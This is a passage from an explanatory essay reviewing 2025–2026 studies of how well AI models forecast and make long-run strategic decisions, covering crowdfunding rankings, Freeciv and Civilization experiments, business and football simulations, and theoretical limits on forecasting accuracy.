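1. GPT-5 wrote an anonymous summary of each project in about 500 words, leaving out how much it had raised so far.
2. Each model read two summaries, analysed them and chose the project that it expected to raise more.
3. It did this for all 435 pairs, in both orders, which makes 870 comparisons.
4. The number of wins determined each project's place in the model's ranking.
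5. Csaszar and colleagues compared that ranking with the actual one.

They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best human expert | 0.45 | 67% |
| Crowd of 346 managers | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest human expert | 0.04 | 52% |

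The "experts" were three current students or recent graduates of an MBA programme with experience in fields such as investment banking, consulting and venture capital, not established investors with a record of successful investments. They ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed, without AI or a search engine. The 346 managers were recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research, and each compared only three pairs. That made about 1,040 judgements, slightly more than one for each of the 870 comparisons. Their ranking is barely a crowd forecast, since a typical one combines many opinions on each question.

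The models' advantage over the managers is clear. Their advantage over the best expert is less certain (p = 0.063), and choosing the best of 20 models after seeing the results inflates its apparent advantage. But several versions of GPT-5 also scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so one model's chance result can't explain the pattern. In a second test on 26 other projects, without human competitors, the models did slightly worse, but the strongest ones mostly stayed near the top.

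The managers did better on another measure. Csaszar and colleagues divided the money raised by each forecaster's top five picks by the amount the actual top five raised. The managers scored 85%, while the best-ranking expert scored 50%. One project alone raised about 41% of the top five's total, so the score depends heavily on whether a forecaster picked that project. Investors would still care about this measure, because a few successes produce most of the profit.

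Does foresight follow general ability? Csaszar and colleagues checked whether three common AI benchmarks predicted the rank correlations of 19 models:

| Benchmark | Rise in rank correlation for one standard deviation (standard error) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert-level questions | 0.084 (0.029) | 32% |
| LiveCodeBench: programming | 0.045 (0.034) | 9% |
| MMLU-Pro: broad knowledge and reasoning | 0.029 (0.035) | 4% |

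Only the coefficient for Humanity's Last Exam was statistically significant. When all three benchmarks were included in one calculation, it rose to 0.154 and the other two became slightly negative. Csaszar and colleagues infer that foresight depends more on combining ideas and reasoning than on recalling facts. They may be right, but 19 models are too few to establish this. The coefficients in the table differ by only about one or two standard errors, and scores on different benchmarks usually rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

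Even scores on Humanity's Last Exam leave about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Claude models ranked near the bottom of the language models despite strong scores elsewhere, and the smallest Gemma model beat the largest. This could mean foresight is partly separate from general ability, which would count against the premise that more intelligence improves everything. But with only 30 projects, some of the variation must be due to chance.

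The task was also narrow. Raising money from the public takes weeks, while building a successful company takes years. The forecasters' choices didn't affect the outcome, no competitor responded to them, and everyone worked from the same short summary. A real investor can interview the founders and help the company after investing. Csaszar and colleagues accept these limits and say their test covers evaluation, only one part of strategy.

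### Conditional and causal questions

Strategy depends on predicting what would happen under each available choice. A government considering a sea wall, for example, needs to estimate the chance of a flood and compare the damage with and without the wall. Most forecasting tests measure how well people or models predict what will happen, not how well they predict the effects of different choices.

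A conditional question asks for the probability of one event if another occurs. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts interviewed for the article thought AI had improved since then but still trailed the best superforecasters. They expected better measurements within a few months.

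Even a perfect conditional forecast may be a poor guide to action, because the condition can be a sign of something else. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election:

| Economy before the election | Chance that the opposition wins | Chance of a recession afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 50% |
| Strong | 20% | 10% |

In this example, who wins has no effect on the economy. But the opposition mostly wins when the economy is already weak, so the chance of a recession is 42% if the opposition wins and 18% if it loses. A voter who took these figures as the effect of the vote would wrongly blame the opposition for a recession. A causal forecast has to separate the effect of the choice from the circumstances that usually accompany it. One approach is to make a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances. When there are a thousand combinations,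 this is impractical for people. AI could do it, but at high expense. At least one company does something like this, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

Causal forecasts are hard to score because history can't be rerun. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) instead uses Freeciv, a computer game in which civilizations compete over hundreds of turns. The researchers save a game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a civilization's treasury, and let the computer play on. They can then score forecasts against what followed from the change. In two small trials, all nine models forecast somewhat better on average when told about the change. Lee and colleagues present these trials as demonstrations of the method, and people are harder to predict than the game's fixed computer players.

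### Long-range questions

Freeciv also makes it possible to test long-range forecasts without waiting. Models read a report on turn 60 and predicted events 30 to 210 turns later. Their average Brier score was 0.205 at the shortest range, peaked at 0.287 at 150 turns and was 0.264 at the longest. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so the models did worse than that at long range. They were too confident. In a related analysis, civilizations' treasuries fell below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts in about half of the cases at the longest ranges, when this should have happened only 10% of the time.

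This doesn't show that people are better at long-range forecasts. Ten people tried a few of the questions, and their combined forecasts scored about the same as giving every possible answer equal probability. The models were also mostly from 2025, before AI forecasters caught up with the Pros on Metaculus.

There is even less evidence from the real world. A season of the Metaculus Cup lasts four months, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check their five-year predictions. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better for predictions years ahead, but he can't test this either. Researchers could test long-range prediction sooner with a model trained only on old texts, like the one that could try to rediscover general relativity. They could ask it about decades that have already passed, provided that its training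 data contained no later information.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Good forecasters have failed most visibly at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. A 5% forecast of an event that happens has a squared error of 0.95², or about 0.90.

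One such miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But Astral Codex Ten points to a more worrying record, a long list of other failed AI forecasts collected by the writer Benjamin Todd.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that forecasts were accurate for some benchmarks and too low for others. The median forecast for the 2025 score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But the forecast was about 13 percentage points too low for a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

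Some experts suspect that these misses reflect a single mistake. If AI advances faster than a forecaster expects, their forecasts about mathematics, programming and cybersecurity will all be too low, so a long list of errors may contain little more information than one error. On this view, forecasters were unlucky and may do better in future. However, Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, which is harder to explain as bad luck.

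A more likely explanation is that a method which works in most fields fails in this one. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened, then adjust slightly for the present case. Metaculus similarly tells its own AI forecasters to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This works well for most elections and wars, but badly for a technology that improves several times faster than anything in the historical record.

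Alexander asked the Forecasting Research Institute whether telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress would help. The researchers said it would not, because the system raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply for each.

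## Strategic foresight as long-run decision making

Strategic foresight also requires choosing what to do, and a good forecaster can still choose badly. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on a sea wall that would prevent $100 million of flood damage. The wall is worth building if the chance of a flood is above 10%. If the true chance is 20% and the forecast is 40%, the error adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score but does no harm, because the government builds the wall either way. If the true chance is 11% and the forecast is 9%, the error adds only 0.0004, but the government doesn't build the wall and is $1 million worse off on average.

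Making a series of decisions is harder still. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) describes strategic decisions as interdependent, partly irreversible, high-stakes and deeply uncertain, with results that come late and are hard to interpret. Rivals may also respond to a decision in ways that undermine the forecast behind it. If a company cuts its prices, for example, its competitors may cut theirs, and its sales forecast will no longer hold. Practice also helps less, because a chief executive may make only a few such decisions in a career, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of finished games.

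### Running a battery company for eight years

Allen and McDonald tested language models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. The player runs a fictional battery manufacturer with two technologies. The old one brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player sets a sales forecast, a price and five research budgets for each technology, which makes 112 numbers over eight years. The main difficulties are as follows:

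1. Research spending can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue, so there is never enough for everything.
2. Around year 4, foreign competition drives down sales of the old technology. Good management can soften the fall but not prevent it.
3. Research on the supercapacitor earns almost nothing for several years. If the player funds the right features for long enough, its market then grows very fast.
4. The simulation fires a player who badly misses the sales forecasts or loses money three years in a row.

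A player who spends everything on the old technology can make good profits but usually ends with a weaker company than at the start. A player who invests too much in the supercapacitor too early loses the profits that pay for the research. The best results usually come from protecting the old business while making modest early investments in the new one.

The simulation has no official definition of winning, so Allen and McDonald created a composite score:

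Score = (*P* + *R* + *E*)/3

*P* is total profit over the eight years, *E* is revenue from the supercapacitor in the final year, and *R* is all other revenue. Each is rescaled so that the worst run in the data gets 0 and the best gets 1.

The study ran 21 proprietary and 13 open models through the Back Bay Battery simulation and compared them with the first complete runs of 249 MBA students at a leading American business school between 2018 and 2025. Four of six models asked about the simulation could describe it in detail, so the researchers disguised its names, for instance calling the supercapacitor the "Quantum Storage Cell". None of the six recognised the disguised company name.

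The earliest models, such as GPT-3.5, did much worse than the students. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. But GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below it, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 at the end of 2025. Up to o4-mini, models that scored higher on a test of graduate-level science also tended to do better at the simulation, but among the strongest models the relationship reversed.

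These stronger models made high profits but neglected the supercapacitor. In one explanation, GPT-5 stopped research on it because of long lead times and a poor fit with current customer demand. These are weak reasons for delay, since a technology that takes years to develop needs funding years before customers want it.

### Whether the decline is real

If stronger models are worse at long-run decisions, that would be direct evidence against the premise that more intelligence improves performance at everything. Allen and McDonald suspect that training for coding, chat and science has made models worse at handling uncertainty. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, and simpler explanations may account for much of the decline.

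The composite score gives profit a weight of only a third, and neither the students nor the models were told how their results would be combined. If a cautious model scores 0.9 on profit, 0.3 on other revenue and 0.1 on the supercapacitor, and a balanced one scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the balanced model wins by 0.57 to 0.43. But if profit counted for more than about 54% and the other two measures shared the rest equally, the cautious model would win. Models that neglected the supercapacitor may have forecast poorly, or they may have treated making money as the goal.

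The ranking also changed when Allen and McDonald changed the set-up:

| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard | o3-mini came first, and GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly |
| No firing | GPT-5.2 came first and o3-mini fell noticeably, but GPT-5 and o3 still earned little from the supercapacitor |
| Instructions to focus on the new technology | Newer models generally did better than older ones, though the average score was lower |

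In the standard version, o3-mini often did well because its conservative prices kept it from being fired. It invested little in the supercapacitor, so its first place is poor evidence of foresight. In the third version, models like o3-mini spent so much on the supercapacitor that the simulation fired them early. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still did worse than the lighter models did with the standard instructions, so misunderstanding the goal doesn't fully explain their weakness.

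The decline doesn't follow release dates closely either. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, but o4-mini came second and o3 fell below the students' average. The best models were mostly smaller and cheaper, so the difference may depend more on how developers trained particular models than on a general effect of progress.

All these results come from a single simulation, in which the new technology reliably takes off once research passes a threshold. Many promising technologies never take off in real markets. A model with a fixed preference for new technology would do well in this simulation without any foresight, and a cautious model might do better in one where the supercapacitor failed.

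The newest models in the study are a year old. *BBB Benchmark*, the public results page, also describes steady improvement followed by a recent decline. But GPT-5.2 placed first without firing, which suggests that the weakness was already disappearing in some models by December 2025.

### Scoreboard traps

The models' neglect of the supercapacitor resembles a more general mistake of preferring whatever looks best now. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, measured this mistake in Freeciv, the game of competing civilizations that Lee and colleagues used to test forecasts. Freeciv shows a running score based on citizens, technologies, wonders and culture. A "scoreboard trap" is a pair of positions in which the one with the higher current score leads to the worse result later.

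In one pair that Liu and colleagues plot, game A has the higher score until turn 50, but for part of that time game B is heading for the higher score at turn 120. The game's rules suggest how this can happen. Founding a city requires a unit of Settlers, which costs two citizens. Suppose each citizen is worth one point, and two players each have a city of six citizens on turn 20. Alice keeps all of hers. Bob spends two on Settlers, who found a second city with one citizen on turn 25. If every city then gains one citizen every five turns, the scores are:

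| Turn | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 20, after Bob trains the Settlers | 6 | 4 |
| 30 | 8 | 8 |
| 60 | 14 | 20 |

Anyone who looks only at the score on turn 20 will prefer Alice's position. The Settlers are visible on turn 20 too, but a judge has to work out what they will be worth, which depends partly on when the game ends. If it ended on turn 25, Alice would win by 7 to 6 and Bob's investment would have been a mistake.

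Liu and colleagues looked for real traps by saving Freeciv games part-way through and having the game's built-in computer players finish each one eight times. They kept only the pairs with a clear difference in average final score, and 26% of these were traps. The rate fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last, because early investments have more time to produce returns. Across eight strategy games, the rate ranged from 8% in backgammon to 68% in Othello, where a player with many discs early on often loses them later.

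Liu and colleagues then asked six language models which position in each pair would end better. The models were right on only 26–34% of traps, below the 50% expected from guessing, but on 77–82% of the other pairs. Mostly following the score would produce this pattern, since always choosing the higher score gets every trap wrong and every other pair right. GPT-6 Astra did best on traps. If 26% of pairs are traps, its results imply an overall accuracy of about 69%, compared with 74% for always choosing the higher score. A warning that the score can mislead raised the stronger models' accuracy on traps only to 32–38%.

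A much smaller model did far better after training. Liu and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B, which had scored 26% on traps, and trained it on 10,800 pairs labelled with the results of finished games. It then chose correctly in 77.5% of traps and 88% of other pairs, or about 85% overall at the rate traps occur in Freeciv. The labels were crucial, since in a smaller experiment training on real outcomes gave 61% on traps, while training on the same pairs labelled with GPT-5.6's opinions gave 39%. The descriptions of the positions therefore contained the information needed to avoid many of the traps, but the other models failed to use it. "Whether creativity and foresight improve together" discusses what such training implies for other abilities.

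The trained judge had less of an advantage under an older set of Freeciv rules that it had not seen in training. It scored 59% on traps, compared with 49% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The "better" position is also just the one from which the built-in players got a better result. A stronger player might do better from the other position.

Judging positions well also differed from playing well. Liu and colleagues used the judge's ratings as rewards to train another small model to play Freeciv. When training games began at turn 40, with 80 turns left, the playing model improved by 8.9 points, compared with 5.0 when the only reward was the final score. Over full games, the best version that used the judge finished with 23.4 points, but versions trained only on the running score or only on the final score reached 23.3 and 23.2. Training on the judge's ratings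 alone gave 21.3. The judge was least useful early in the game, when investments matter most, because its ratings at that stage hardly correlated with final results.

### Planning and modelling opponents in short games

Models do much better in games that last only a few decisions. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 50 two-player betting games that a program had newly generated, so the models could not have memorised them. In one game, each player holds three of eight cards, bets, and may peek at one of the opponent's cards at a 50% risk of losing a chip. The models played more than 40,000 matches.

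For 27 of the games, Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In these games one player's gain is the other's loss, so nobody, however intelligent, can expect to do better against an equilibrium strategy than the game's equilibrium value. Five leading models achieved that value within the margin of error, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra made a perfect choice in 99.1% of the decisions that the researchers could score. That is already close to the best possible play in these small games, so people can't beat it by much.

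Planning ahead separated strong models from weak ones. Shadarevian and colleagues measured how much the best move in each game depended on what would happen later. The gap between the top models and the weakest was 1.9 chips larger in the third of games where later events mattered most than in the third where they mattered least. In those games, models also tended to win more when their written reasoning planned further ahead. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if planning helped.

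Reasoning about the opponent brought no similar benefit. In five solved games against computer programs, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 played almost perfectly after reading the program's full strategy. When the strategy was hidden, they achieved 81% and 71% of the possible improvement over the worst response. But each match lasted a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so they had little to learn from, as a person would have in the same position.

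Success in these games seems to carry over to other short ones. The models ranked in nearly the same order on six new games, including a market and a negotiation, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation remained strong after Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for the models' ratings in a popular contest between chatbots. Strategic skill may therefore be partly separate from what makes a chatbot popular, although the estimate is imprecise because it covers only ten models.

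### Carrying out a plan over hundreds of decisions

In longer games, models have to track what is happening and remember their plans. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on Civilization VI, a commercial relative of Freeciv in which a game can last more than 300 turns. The models won three of 23 games against the built-in opponents, too few to rank them.

Many of the mistakes occurred because the models didn't request information they needed. A model saw only what it requested, and its instructions advised checking every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but the models checked only every 30–75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight, the model never checked during that time. In the other 12 it checked and still lost, so closer attention might not have prevented many of the defeats.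 The interface made tracking rivals harder for the models than it would be for a person, who sees much of the same information on the screen without asking.

The models also left many of their own plans unfinished. Andrews and colleagues examined 142 specific commitments from the models' written plans, such as founding a second city. They gave half credit for partial completion, and the three models with enough data scored between 48% and 66% after ten turns. Allowing 20 turns raised the overall score only from 58% to 63%. Some of these failures may have been sensible changes of plan, which the method can't distinguish from forgetting.

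*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested planning over a longer period by having 15 models each run a simulated football club for 20 years. Nobody can see a player's true ability, and investments in facilities and young players take years to pay off. The models face about 340 to 400 decision points and remember only what they write in a notebook. The final score combines trophies, the growth in the club's value and the value of its players.

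As with scoreboard traps, early success was a poor guide to the final result. In one of the three simulated worlds, the ranking after five years had a correlation of only 0.19 with the final ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after five and ten years but finished 12th, while Claude Fable 5, which won, was fifth after five years.

Fable 5 also adjusted its investments to the time remaining. In the last four years, it made 0.8 spending decisions a season on facilities and youth, down from 2.4. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building facilities in year 19, too late to benefit. Across the 15 models, cutting back near the end correlated with a higher final score, at 0.58. But Wang and colleagues examined six kinds of behaviour in few models, so one correlation of that size could be due to chance.

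In year 10, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its notebook that it should spend its idle cash on better players, and it made a similar note in year 19, but it finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent. A forecasting test would miss this failure because the model correctly identified what would help but didn't do it.

The models were also poor at learning what sellers would accept. The typical model made 30 offers for every player it signed, and even Fable 5 needed nine. A script that could see the hidden prices needed only one. That comparison is unfair, especially since each rejected bid raised the hidden price. But unlike the models in the betting games, these models had hundreds of rejections to learn from, and they still kept bidding too low.

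The results changed considerably when Wang and colleagues put all 15 models into one league, where each faced stronger rivals. The reigning champion kept its title in only two of 19 seasons. Fable 5 still had the best final score, but Kimi K2.6 fell from second place to ninth and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from ninth to third. This was a single run, so chance may explain some of the movement, but success against fixed opponents is evidently a weak guide to success against rivals who compete for the same players.

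Giving a model more responsibility can also make it perform worse. In *FromPitch2Board*, Zang (2026) expanded the manager's job in stages in another football simulation. GPT-5.6 averaged 46 league points when it only coached the team and 58 when it could also buy players. When it also handled sales and budgets, its average fell to 47 and it skipped 58% of its decisions, up from 1%. The other three models mostly kept or increased their lead over a simple rule-based manager as their duties expanded. Two of them, both from DeepSeek, also did better at full management when run inside other programs, such as Claude Code, than in the basic set-up. The software around a model therefore causes some of its apparent poor judgement.

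### Comparisons with people

Falling short of perfect play, or of a script that can see hidden information, doesn't make a model worse than people. Only two of these studies tested people at all:

| Study | People tested | Other standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and McDonald | 249 MBA students | Other models |
| Wang and colleagues | Six first-time players | Scripts, including one that could see hidden information |
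| Liu and colleagues | None | Results of replayed games |
| Shadarevian and colleagues | None | Perfect play in 27 games |
| Andrews and colleagues | None | Built-in opponents |
| Zang | None | A rule-based manager |

The two comparisons with humans gave different results. In the football simulation of Wang and colleagues, the best person scored 74.6, the second-best scored 60, and the other four lost their jobs so often that their runs ended early. Twelve of the 15 models averaged higher than the best person, and Fable 5 averaged 90.9, close to the 95.5 of the script with hidden information. In the battery simulation, several leading models of 2025 did worse than the average student.

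Neither comparison involved proven experts. The six football players were new to the simulation and spent between one and a half and ten hours on it, so they might have improved greatly on a second attempt. The models were new to it too, but the results of six beginners are weak evidence of how well an experienced manager would do. The MBA students had an advantage because their course covered the conflict between old and new technologies that the simulation is about. They also played outside class, and Allen and McDonald can't rule out that some of the later students used AI.

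The people in the football study showed some strengths the models lacked. They worked out general rules for themselves, changed policies that weren't working, and built a tool outside the game to track information the game didn't display. Wang and colleagues suggest testing whether a person and a model would do better together than either alone, but haven't done so.

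## Limits that more intelligence cannot remove

A better player would avoid many of the mistakes in these simulations, such as forgetting a plan, but some losses are unavoidable. Nobody, however intelligent, can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average. The argument for uniformity assumes that humans are not already near such a limit in any domain, and that assumption looks weakest in forecasting.

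### What a perfect forecaster would score

Let *p* be the best probability that the available evidence supports, and *f* the probability that a forecaster states. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is then

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *f*)²

The term (*p* − *f*)² comes from the forecaster's mistake, and better judgement can reduce it to zero. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is irreducible error, which remains even when the forecast is perfect. If *p* is 0.3, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and someone who says 0.4 averages 0.22, a difference of only 0.01 however much they differ in intelligence.

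Irreducible error depends on the evidence available, so new evidence can lower it. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a barometer divides the days into two equal groups, one with a 50% chance of rain and the other with a 10% chance. Without the barometer, the lowest possible average squared error is 0.21. With it, the lowest average is 0.25 for the first group and 0.09 for the second, or 0.17 overall.

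The limit on forecasting accuracy is hard to locate. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is right about how often it rains, but that record doesn't show that a barometer would improve the forecasts. Superforecasters' scores likewise don't show how much of their remaining error a better forecaster could remove. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* treats the distance to the theoretical limit as an open question that further progress in AI may help answer.

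### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, they grow about a thousandfold in ten days (2^10 is 1,024), so measuring a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about ten days. Measuring a million times more precisely extends them by about twenty.

Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave a 70% chance that AI systems will be able to build 30-day deterministic weather models by 2050. If errors double every day, forecasting the extra 15 days would require measurements about 33,000 times as precise.

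The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double faster than errors in large ones. Suppose halving the initial error extends the forecast by one day, halving it again adds half a day, the next halving adds a quarter, and so on. Then no improvement in measurement could extend the forecast by more than two days. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, quotes Lorenz's conclusion that "precise, very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent".

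Chaos would limit a superintelligence too, but it rules out exact predictions more than broad ones. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that forecasters can tell whether a strong El Niño is likely in six months, even though nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day that far ahead. A government planning a sea wall for the 2080s needs a good estimate of how often floods of each height will come, not the date of each flood. It is unclear how well the comparison with weather applies to politics, since nobody seems to have measured how quickly errors in political forecasts grow.

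### Forecasts that change the outcome

Governments and companies react to one another, as Brenner notes, whereas an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Governments and companies also react to forecasts. Suppose every driver in a city uses the same app, which announces the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge. If it announces 50% or less, drivers take the bridge and the chance of a jam is 90%. If it announces more than 50%, most of them take the tunnel and the chance is 10%. Any chance the app announces will therefore be wrong.

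No announcement can be accurate, even if the app's developers know everything about traffic. The best choice is to announce 50%, which has an expected score of 0.09 + (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.25, the same as a forecast made with no knowledge. If the app kept its forecast private and drivers took the bridge as usual, a forecast of 90% would have an expected score of 0.09.

A forecast is easier to get right when people react to it gradually. Suppose the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.5*f*, where *f* is the announced probability. Announcing 60% makes the chance exactly 60%. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a forecast that matches the resulting chance always exists if people's reactions have no sudden jumps. But the expected score is 0.24, compared with 0.09 without an announcement, because the announcement makes the outcome less certain.

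Rivals can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die is using an equilibrium strategy, like those in the betting games, and will break even on average against any superintelligence that can't see the die. This defence is of limited use in real conflicts, since people would have to work out which actions to mix and how often to choose each one.

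### Missing evidence and closed minds

Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States went 38 days without flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba. Brenner recounts that CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviets had not placed offensive missiles there, because the Soviets had never done anything like it. In 1973 the head of Israel's military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to.

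Brenner uses both cases to show what AI can't fix, but the missing photographs left the analysts with more irreducible error. In 1973 the evidence was available, so the mistake lay mostly in the gap between *p* and *f*, which a better forecaster could have closed. A leader might still have ignored the better forecast, but then the limit would be the leader's judgement.

Missing evidence limits a superintelligence only until it gets the evidence. Even without photographs, a good analyst in 1962 could have said the evidence was too thin and asked for a reconnaissance flight. Brenner also warns that systems trained on historical data tend to assume the future will resemble the past. This is a weakness of present methods and may help explain the poor forecasts of AI progress, but it doesn't limit every possible system.

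Many current weaknesses of AI forecasters are more mundane. Robert de Neufville, the forecaster who works with Preseen, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents can't always read web pages that people can read. He takes such fixable flaws as a sign that the agents are not close to their ceiling. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many forecasters think AI struggles with geopolitical questions when data are sparse. If people do better with the same data, the AI's extra error must be reducible.

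### Problems that take too long to compute

Sometimes all the evidence is available, and the difficulty is working out what follows from it. A chess position contains everything needed to determine who wins with perfect play. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that for chess on an *n*-by-*n* board, without a rule that ends long games in a draw, no algorithm can determine the winner from every position in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*^10. Unlike many results about hard problems, this one rests on no unproved assumption.

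A faster computer can search only a little further ahead in chess, because searching four more moves multiplies the lines to examine by about 1.5 million.

But a machine can play better than humans even when hardness prevents it from playing perfectly. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem describes how difficulty grows with the size of the board, so it doesn't measure how hard ordinary chess is, and people face the same difficulty as machines. When computers first beat the world champion, a one-pawn handicap would have been enough to restore the human lead, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. The best programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns, so perfect play, though out of reach, was far enough above the best human play to leave room for a large lead.

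### The argument that human forecasters are near the limit

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that machines dominate chess because people are slow, and that speed matters little in most other tasks. In many of those tasks, including forecasting and persuasion, they think irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the best achievable level.

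They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They also admit that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human failings, such as poorly calibrated probabilities.

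By late 2026, AI forecasters had roughly matched the best human forecasters in tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute says its own results are more consistent with AI matching those people than surpassing them. In July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table of dataset questions, but many of those questions have little to do with geopolitics.

None of this clearly refutes Narayanan and Kapoor. If people are near the limit, we should expect AI to catch up and then stop improving. But a system that will eventually far outperform people would also have to match them first, and the rapid improvement of AI forecasters over the past year doesn't show where it will stop.

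In December 2025 Ren and Khoja proposed a more definite test. They gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. AI could meet this standard by beating superforecasters who work without AI, or by achieving a lower Brier score than a respected forecasting platform on a representative set of questions. Nobody has shown the first result. Cassi's system arguably achieved the second, since it scored better than the market on ForecastBench, but the superforecasters also beat the market. A system can therefore pass the test without being better than the best human forecasters.

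### Replies and a later clarification

Critics accept that some forecasting error is irreducible but see no reason to think humans have already reached that minimum. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have chosen professional pundits. Someone in 2010 would have chosen individual superforecasters, and someone later would have chosen teams of them. People overtook each supposed limit with better selection, methods or tools. This is good evidence that the best performance so far need not be the limit, but forecasters approaching a limit would also keep setting records, by ever smaller margins. AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields.

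*AI is Not Normal Technology* adds the example of protein structure prediction, where accuracy had stalled at about 40%, for reasons other than speed, before AlphaFold reached about 90%. The comparison with forecasting is imperfect because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, so there was little irreducible error. Nobody knows whether the evidence available a year before an election determines the winner to a similar degree.

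Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the question in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They don't regard irreducible error as fixed, since better polling, training and research can all improve forecasts. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from huge amounts of computation, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can get almost all the useful information out of the evidence. They also count AI among the tools that make people more capable.

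This last point risks making the claim impossible to refute. If people may use the best AI forecaster, they can always match it by copying its answer. In chess, adding a person to the strongest program stopped helping around 2013, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*. A fairer test would restrict the human team to simple tools, as the original prediction does, or measure whether people's adjustments still improve an AI's forecasts.

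The evidence on persuasion is less direct. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests. They think even tests in which participants gave a £20 bonus to charity are too mild, since people often donate voluntarily.

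### How much room forecasting may have

Daniel Reeves agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting but disagrees with them about AI more broadly, because he expects it to become far better than people at most other things. His 2010 study of prediction markets found that they beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues, measured by the typical size of the error. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he argues that most things people want to predict are chaotic, so AI will become only slightly better than people at predicting them. He limits this claim to the next couple of years and says it may not hold for a real superintelligence.

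Astral Codex Ten replies that sports are a poor guide because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches even. The markets' Brier scores in sports were only about 0.04 better than always predicting 50%, while the professionals' scores on Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions were about 0.13 better. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated the objection and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, where the markets' lead was still small. But those games are still sports, so the comparison with Metaculus is more relevant here.

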